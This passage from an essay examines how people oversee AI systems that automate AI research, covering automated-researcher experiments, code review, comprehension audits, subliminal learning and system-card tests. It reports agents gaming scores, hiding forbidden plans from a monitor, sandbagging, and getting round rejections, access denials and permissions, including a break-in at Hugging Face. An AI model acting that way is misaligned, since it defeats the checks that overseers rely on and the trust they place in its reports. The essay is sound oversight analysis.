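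These figures need caution because Anthropic compiled them from internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model reading such records could easily miss direction that a researcher gave in conversation. The overall percentage also combines very different kinds of work. Epoch AI's list of research tasks has six categories, according to a summary by Envisioning, and the first is "Decide". Leading 26% of all work might mean leading much of the building and running of experiments and very little of the deciding.

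For task specification, the move from level 3 to level 4 matters more than the exact percentage. A person directing the work closely can notice a default choice and correct it when it comes up, but someone who gives only a high-level prompt has to anticipate the choice or find it afterwards.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, which is compatible with the same trend. In September the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so someone must have defined those tasks well. OpenAI also reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This figure measures how much work people delegate, not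 how many researchers agents could replace, but it does mean that each person's directions have to cover more work than before.

Outside assessments agree that people still choose the agenda. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The limit to disclosed systems matters because they also found no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated or how much improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. In November, the non-profit METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal research. METR found that human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger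 role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

These sources are therefore good evidence that people choose the research programme, which supports the reply's first premise, that people set the objectives. They contain much less evidence about the many smaller choices within a task.

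### An experiment with a single score

Anthropic has run two experiments in which people wrote the instruction and agents did nearly all the research. The first concerned weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, the stronger with about eight times as many weights as the weaker. The weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and the strong model has to learn from those labels without copying the errors.

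They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score the strong model reaches with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct labels, a score of 75% gives a PGR of 0.75. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was preferred. The researchers also used tasks on judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, mostly to test whether methods carried over.

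For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, which came to 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. They proposed their own methods, trained models, and shared results on a forum. Their best method reached 0.97. The result is impressive, although the people only tuned known methods, and the agents could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked.

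The human direction that helped was quite loose. Agents improved much faster when each received a different, vaguely described line of research. Without one, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. In preliminary runs, agents performed worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps.

Setting the score was more difficult. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' computers and tried hard to eliminate shortcuts, but the agents found several:

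- On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one.
- On the programming task, they wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the weak teacher and the strong model unnecessary.
- They trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next round.
- They changed their answer to one example, left the rest alone, and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

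The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to patch the environment, the agents found new ones. A cap on submissions worked only when it was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

The programming trick shows clearly how an instruction can fail. Running code is an excellent way to find out whether it works, and in most jobs an employer would be pleased with it. It was cheating here only because the researchers wanted to learn about supervision by a weak teacher, and the score counted correct labels however the agents obtained them. Wen and colleagues are experts on this problem, so the fact that they struggled to close the gaps is considerable evidence that careful wording alone won't close them.

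They also tested how well the methods transferred. The best one also worked on the mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When they tried one of the top-performing methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect that their own implementation was partly to blame. Still, anyone looking only at the PGR would have expected a much larger improvement. They conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from proposing and trying out ideas to designing the tests.

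### An experiment with several tests and a hidden one

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave their agents a much fuller instruction. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, the researchers specified:

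- an objective, stated as a particular behaviour to fix, such as saying something the model has internal grounds to regard as false when a user presses it;
- a score based on three to five benchmarks that approached the behaviour from different directions;
- constraints, which forbade the agents to use benchmark data, to copy the behaviour of stronger models, or to reduce general capability significantly;
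- a budget of one processor and roughly 30 minutes of training for each method;
- a stopping rule of 48 hours, or earlier if progress levelled off.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each behaviour entirely hidden from the agents.

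The best methods closed from 26% of the distance, for flattery, to 96%, for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. On the hidden benchmarks, the leading method beat the original model for all ten behaviours. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations that were designed to provoke bad behaviour and had not been used to choose the methods. This is better evidence of transfer than the weak-to-strong project produced. The breadth of the score seems to have mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark.

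The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, since the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So the essential human contribution was choosing the behaviours, tests and rules.

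Cheating was rarer, but an AI monitor still flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. No flagged attempt became a reported result. The figure covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

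The rule about general capability is the closest thing in either experiment to the director's demand for equal capability. Chen and colleagues tested college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They disqualified a method if its result on any of these tests was clearly worse than the original model's, meaning that its range of plausible values (the 95% confidence interval) lay entirely below the original model's. They acknowledge that a method "may harm unmeasured capabilities", as happened in the example when the model lost its tendency to admit mistakes.

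Such a rule can also miss losses in the capabilities it does measure. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the old model answers 70% correctly. The confidence interval extends about four points on either side, so the new model could score seven points lower and still pass. A loss of that size may be acceptable in one experiment, but if a laboratory compares each model only with its predecessor, several such losses could accumulate without any model failing the test. The director would do better to compare every successor with the original model and state the largest loss she will accept.

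Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to building a successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Because reducing one fault can make another worse, they had the agent work on all ten behaviours together. They also prohibited methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more often that it was being tested. After about 60 hours, the best version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This comparison probably favours the agent, because its search optimised performance on the same kind of simulated conversation used for the final score. People could write the rules against these side-effects only after learning that they occur, and nobody would yet have a benchmark or a rule for a new kind of failure.

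### Predicting what people would approve of

Drexler's approval models, which predict people's reactions, could fill some of these gaps. They would start from a general estimate of what people want, and the instructions for a particular task would then refine it.

This approach has much in its favour. People often recognise a bad result they would never have thought to forbid, and a model trained on many such reactions could apply what it learned to thousands of small choices. It would probably flag a plan to remove examples of a model admitting its mistakes, even if no rule mentioned them. The laboratory could also test the model fairly directly by comparing its predictions with people's judgements on new cases.

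However, an approval model is also a product of services, and someone has to accept it before anyone can rely on it to fill the gaps in other tasks. Its makers have to choose whose approval it predicts, what examples it learns from, and how to score it. The chat task in the weak-to-strong project was a small example, since the strong model learned to predict which reply was preferred. The agents did extremely well on it, but the method the researchers later moved to production made no measurable difference in that setting. An approval model that predicts opinions well in one setting may likewise do badly in another.

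This objection does not defeat the proposal, because the chain of acceptance can end wherever people can judge for themselves. If the question is whether a reply is rude, the director's staff can read a few hundred replies and see whether the approval model agrees with them. Research decisions are harder to judge. In the example, the services would probably have described their plan as removing data that contributed little to benchmark scores, and the director might well have approved of that description. An approval model that predicted her reaction perfectly would then have repeated her mistake. She needs to know whether she would approve if she understood the consequences. To predict that, a system must first work out how the missing data will change the new model, which is itself a research problem, and she has no easier way to check the answer.

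Searching for approved plans also makes errors more likely to matter. Suppose an approval model accepts 1% of harmful plans. If the services try 500 harmful plans, and the errors are independent, the chance that the model accepts at least one is more than 99%. Nobody has to intend harm for this to happen. Harmful plans may also be cheaper because they cut something that no test measures, so a search for the cheapest approved plan will tend to pick one. Drexler would have the system consult a person in uncertain cases, but that doesn't help if the approval model is confidently wrong.

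A more modest use of approval models avoids much of this. Before the work starts, such a model could list the choices that an instruction leaves open and show the director the most contentious ones. She could then decide for herself whether the services may discard data based on benchmark scores alone. An incomplete list would leave her no worse off than no list, as long as she did not assume it was complete.

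## Reviewing code and experiments

The services will make choices the director did not foresee, however carefully she words her request, and review is her chance to find them. Developers usually review code one pull request at a time, which is a bundle of proposed changes to a shared body of code. Another developer can read the changes, comment on particular lines and approve them, and someone then merges them into the code that everyone uses. Experiments also need review, to check that the code ran the comparison its author describes, that the comparison was fair, and that the conclusion follows from the results.

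Review can fail because there is too much to read or because the work is too hard to understand. Suppose the services make 3,000 changes to the laboratory's code while working on the cheaper model, and one of them is a forty-line filter that removes training documents which add little to benchmark scores. Any competent engineer could read the filter in a few minutes and ask what else those documents were good for. But if the engineers have time for only 500 of the changes, they will probably never see it. More reviewers or fewer changes would help. Now suppose an engineer does read the filter and knows exactly what it removes, but cannot work out how a model trained without those documents will behave. More reviewers would not help much in this case if none of them can work it out either.

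The volume of AI output can become a problem before its difficulty does. A system only has to produce acceptable code cheaply to write more than people can read, because a laboratory can run many copies of it at once. To produce work that experts cannot follow even with plenty of time, it would have to surpass them in some respect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues similarly that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. This order does not hold for everything a laboratory produces, since nobody can read the weights of even today's models, but the argument is convincing for code and experiments.

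### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs ("oversight demand") and how much people actually achieve. They distinguish the amount achieved from oversight capacity, which is what an organisation could achieve with its expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A laboratory may be able to review a change properly but not do so, because of the cost or through carelessness. People disagree about how much oversight is enough, so the paper concentrates on what would make the demand rise or fall.

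Automation could narrow the gap, because researchers who no longer write code have more time to read it, and agents leave detailed logs of their work. A laboratory can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Better systems might make fewer mistakes than people, leaving fewer for reviewers to catch.

Automation could also widen the gap, since agents produce more code and experiments each day and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers could spend the time they save on making AI systems more capable rather than on review, which would increase the demand for oversight.

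### How much people still read

AI systems now write most of the new code at the leading laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues collect the companies' own figures, which are 75% at Google, 80% at OpenAI, and more than 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May 2026. Earlier in the year, Chan and colleagues had cited 50% for Google. These figures don't measure how many of the decisions behind the code were made by AI, or how much of the code people read. Google says that its engineers approve the AI-generated code, but approving code can take one click. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He is only one researcher, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading laboratory publishes any measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce. The best measurements of review come from outside these laboratories.

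In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company decided to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

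The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% and made up much of the difference. Human reviewers still did more in total because the volume of pull requests grew. They must have commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

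The company's software did not obviously get worse. Its developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes than before, and after merging an AI-written change they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The same limit applies to the cheaper model, because nobody would reverse the data filter until someone noticed that the model no longer admitted its mistakes.

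Bodkin and colleagues looked for a similar decline in AI development itself, using public code from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end of that period, they could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests. The true figure is certainly higher, since many tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code as in early 2024.

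People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests with no detected AI use, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted ones was usually about eight percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. The gap was clearest for 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, each with at least 300 merged pull requests in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about a fifth in June 2026, though the recent rate was nearer 40% in projects active throughout the study. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so some of their changes may not involve AI.

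Comments fell much more than review rates. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of code on the ordinary changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes with no detected AI use and to 36% for AI-assisted ones. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers pay less than half as much attention as they used to. But the counts behind these rates also allow a calculation per pull request, which makes the change look smaller:

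| Reviewed pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines changed | about 370 | about 600 | about 770 |
| Comments per pull request | about 1.4 | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |

Comments per line fell partly because reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request and partly because pull requests got longer. If the extra lines are substantial code, people are examining each line much less closely. But the study did not exclude automatically generated files, and if these account for many of the extra lines, attention has declined less than it appears.

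These measures are only proxies for understanding. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments, and better code needs fewer comments. A formal review counts even if the reviewer only glanced at the change. Open-source projects also differ from laboratories, whose staff may discuss a change in person or test it instead of reading it. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither stable nor falling figures can prove how well reviewers understand the code, but they regard the decline as a reason to look more closely.

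Both studies suggest that how closely people review a change depends more on the total amount of work than on whether AI wrote that change. In the open-source projects, changes with no detected AI use also received fewer comments. At the software company, AI-written pull requests received slightly more comments than other pull requests of the same size by the same author, and people were no less likely to review them. Reviewers with too much to read seem to have given less attention to everything.

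Other evidence on AI-assisted changes is less reassuring. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. The review rate was far lower than in the 224 organisations, presumably because the projects differ. The study also found that AI-assisted changes from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Ideally the opposite would be true, since core members are more likely to know what a change might break.

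Many reviewers now use AI to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of professional developers, found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI review because the number of pull requests was growing, but the study did not find that AI review solved this problem. A reviewer who reads an AI system's explanation instead of the code has to rely on the explanation being accurate.

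### What happens to the reviewers' own knowledge

The volume of work can also make it harder to understand. Engineers learn a codebase largely by writing it and fixing it when it breaks. If agents do both, engineers may eventually struggle to follow changes they could once have checked easily.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested part of this. Fifty-two developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could supply complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without using AI.

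The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The difference was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which is much of a reviewer's job. Shen and Tamkin attribute the difference partly to people without the assistant making more mistakes and having to fix them. The assistant did not save significant time on average, because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to it.

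Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Recordings of the sessions showed six patterns of use, including the following four. Four people had the assistant write all the code, and they finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors and averaged 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and worked out the code themselves. They averaged 65% and were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. Two people generated the code first, then questioned the assistant until they understood it, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions. Still, it is encouraging that some people learned while using AI.

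The experiment tested people learning something new, so it does not establish that experienced engineers lose what they already know. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that a professional can be a learner in one area while using expertise in another. Reviewers at an AI laboratory are often in both positions. A senior engineer may have written training code for ten years and still be new to a data-selection system that agents built last month. The assistant in the experiment was GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those laboratories now use, and it worked through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that need less user input to cause a greater loss of knowledge, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

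### Experts can still reject a bad paper

The evidence so far concerns people who had too much to read or had not learned the material, so it doesn't show whether experts with enough time can still judge what AI systems produce. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using two papers that people had written but not yet published. They gave an AI agent each paper's main question and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then graded the results.

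One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was prepared for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and a separate computing allowance for experiments. It could search the web and send drafts to AI reviewers. The agents completed all the engineering with very little help, and each spent less than half of its $3,000.

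The experts were confident in rejecting both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1. They complained of poorly chosen data, unclear writing and unsupported conclusions. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Someone who checked only that the code ran correctly would have missed the problem.

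So experts could still find serious faults in AI research at this level. But the sample is very small. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Several of the study's organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, as they acknowledge. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar weaknesses. Every paper in the study was poor, however, so the study does not show whether the experts would recognise a good AI-written paper or notice the faults in a more persuasive bad one.

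The experts also had much better conditions than most reviewers. They had spent months on the same questions, and each had only one paper to grade. Kirgis and colleagues say that they could study only two papers because grading at this depth takes days. Reviewers in ordinary conditions are less reliable. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments a week could review a few of them as carefully as these experts did, but it would need a way to choose which ones.

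### Examining the researchers

Bodkin and colleagues propose such a method, which they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose some of the laboratory's work, rather than trying to read all of it, and examine the people responsible to find out whether they understood what they approved.

The unit of an audit is a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to the training method or a completed experiment. It may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted its results is answerable for all of it, however much AI did. The audit then proceeds as follows:

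1. **Selection.** The auditors work inside the laboratory for an extended period and follow its projects. They choose some contributions at random and others because of their importance or because of warning signs, such as a sharp fall in review comments.
2. **Preparation.** They study the code, experiments and records without telling the team. If they had not chosen the contribution at random, they may decide that it does not need an examination, and they then write a report explaining why.
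3. **Examination.** The team receives short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Its members may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions.
4. **Grading.** The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They judge what the team understood when it approved the work and disregard anything it learned while preparing for the meeting.
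5. **Response.** After a failure, the laboratory must stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the team has corrected the problem and the auditors have confirmed this. The team can appeal, but the hold stays in place in the meantime.

If the meeting does not happen in time, the contribution also goes on hold, so a team cannot avoid the hold by being too busy to meet. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose permission to release anything and can be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Failures should not count against individuals in their performance reviews, since that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

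The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the reasons for the main decisions, although different members can answer for different parts. It only needs to be familiar with the results and their analysis. It does not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field generally understands, because no team could meet that requirement.

An invented example in the paper shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built a program, mostly with coding agents, that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. People have reviewed every pull request. The team's leader describes the system well and says that it leaves out any experiment that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median from the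 other experiments. A model could therefore be selected partly on scores for tests it never took. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

### How many audits are enough

An audit programme can examine only a small sample of a laboratory's work. If a proportion *p* of contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

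1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits all pass with probability 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, so the auditors have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest budget for three months. If only 5% of contributions would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. The table adds a failure rate of 1% and the results of keeping to 17 audits:

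| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Chance with 17 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 58% |
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 16% |

Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a rare gap. Passing all 17 audits would not rule out a failure rate as high as one contribution in six, because the laboratory would still have about a 5% chance of that result. If the data filter for the cheaper model were the only serious problem among a thousand contributions, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of selecting it. Auditors can improve on this by looking for warning signs, provided the dangerous contributions are the ones that show them.

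The calculation also assumes that contributions fail independently and that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. If audits detected only half of such cases, the chance of each audit finding one would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and a 99% chance of finding at least one would require 35 audits instead of 17.

More audits would be expensive but feasible. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, plus 150 hours of the laboratory staff's time. At that rate, 90 audits in three months would require about eight auditors. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it might struggle to find eight people with enough expertise who are independent of the company.

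### What a pass would establish

Nobody has yet carried out a comprehension audit at a leading laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading standards as immature and propose a pilot, without holds, to test, among other things, whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, the result would not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. They acknowledge that companies might weaken the standards under competitive pressure and that auditors who depend on a laboratory for access may hesitate to fail it. Secret projects could avoid the auditors altogether, although large ones would be hard to hide because they use so much computing power.

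Even a well-run audit tests only whether people understand their work, not whether they are right. In a second invented example, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test, and reports only the more normal result. The engineer can describe the possible causes but cannot justify leaving out the first result. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Passing such teams encourages honesty, because people can admit to poor judgement without failing. But the laboratory may then release a model based on a test result that nobody has justified.

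An audit could help the research director a lot if the auditors happened to choose the data filter. They would ask what the discarded documents contained and why the team thought it was safe to remove them. If nobody could answer, the model would stay on hold while someone found out, and that person might find the examples of the old model admitting its mistakes. But if the team had looked through the documents, explained the filter clearly, and honestly reported that no benchmark result had changed, it would deserve to pass, even if nobody had thought to test whether the new model still admitted its mistakes.

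## Accepting a new model

Engineers can read the data filter, and auditors can check whether the engineers understood it. The model the research produces is harder to review because it will make its own decisions. The research director has to accept or reject it when people can read only parts of it and it has done almost none of its work.

### What people can read and what they can only sample

A model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output. Its training recipe sets out the stages of training, the data sources and the scoring rules. Both are ordinary code and text, so the director's staff can read them, question the engineers and rerun parts of the training. They can learn how the laboratory produced the weights this way, but little about how the model will behave.

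The staff can read any single training document, but there are far too many to read them all. Suppose one document in 100,000 shows a model admitting a mistake. Someone who reads 10,000 documents at random has less than a 10% chance of finding one. A keyword search would do much better, but only if someone thought to look for such examples.

A model's weights are still almost unreadable. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, can link some patterns of internal activity to recognisable states, such as treating a situation as a test. They can't yet list a model's goals or everything it is disposed to do.

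### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Suppose the staff did somehow read every document. They could still miss something, because a model can acquire a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure with small open models to find out when the effect occurs:

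1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw away every response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They gave the student 50 different prompts, such as a question about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

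In one version of the experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the same model without the training. Anyone who read the training data before approving it would have seen only numbers.

The original paper includes a theorem about why this can happen when teacher and student share a base model, meaning that they start from the same weights. The main idea takes only a few lines. Call the shared weights θ, and suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

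Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's change came from a training step towards loving wolves, a step of imitation on lists of numbers will, to a first approximation, either bring the student closer to loving wolves or make no difference. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change then has a different effect in each.

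The theorem covers one small step, and it guarantees a direction rather than a noticeable effect. It also doesn't quite fit the experiment with wolves, where the teacher had different instructions instead of different weights. So the size of the effect is a question for experiments, and the results of Nief and colleagues are fairly reassuring. They link the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of further training. LoRA leaves a table of weights W₀ as it is and learns a correction made of two thin tables:

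W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r is the width of the thin tables. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and almost gone at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and the Llama 3.1 models did not show the effect.

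They conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That seems right for the small models they studied, and it makes accidental transmission through a full training run look less likely. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in larger OpenAI models using OpenAI's own training service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

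The researchers also found that the student showed its preference mainly when the test began with the same background instructions as the training. When they left those instructions out, the share of answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. A tester who did not know which instructions to include would probably have passed the model.

The origin of the cheaper model's weights and data matters to the director. If the services trained it from new random weights on documents written by people, the theorem gives her no cause for concern. If they started from the old model's weights and used text written by a model related to the old one, the conditions are much closer to those in the theorem. She would need to test the model itself, because reading the text would not be enough.

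### Tests of what a model can do

Laboratories publish much of their evidence about a new model in a document called a system card. Many of the results concern the model's capabilities, and companies use them to decide what safeguards it needs. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic judged that the model was far from able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures also did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development over a sustained period.

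METR (2026) tested the same model for ten business days, using five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public competition in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to assess whether Opus 5.5 had any particular alignment properties, though readers who know only that an outside organisation tested the model could easily assume that it checked the model's goals.

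Capability results can be hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In its trial submissions, the model included code that revealed hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. By November, METR was warning that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure, in the full title of the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

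A model might also hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming on a test, which is called sandbagging. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Once evaluators have ruled out cheating, a good score establishes that a model has an ability, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it lacks one. The director can't learn from either score what the model would use the ability for.

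### Tests of what a model does

Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where it could do something its developers don't want, and record what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains some of the most detailed results available, mostly comparing Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model is told that an automatic reviewer has rejected an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of cases and Astra never did. In another, the model meets an obstacle such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%.

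OpenAI also gave both models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra in none. OpenAI developed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and says it did not build training exercises to match the test. It built the tests involving the rejected action and the obstacle after Astra finished training.

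A model that has practised on a test may have learned only to pass it, so passing may not show what goals the model has. If the model also behaves well in varied situations that are new to it, including ones where breaking a rule would help it succeed, the results begin to support a claim about its dispositions, such as that it has learned to respect limits. This support is indirect, because the developers infer the disposition from the behaviour, but people infer one another's intentions in much the same way.

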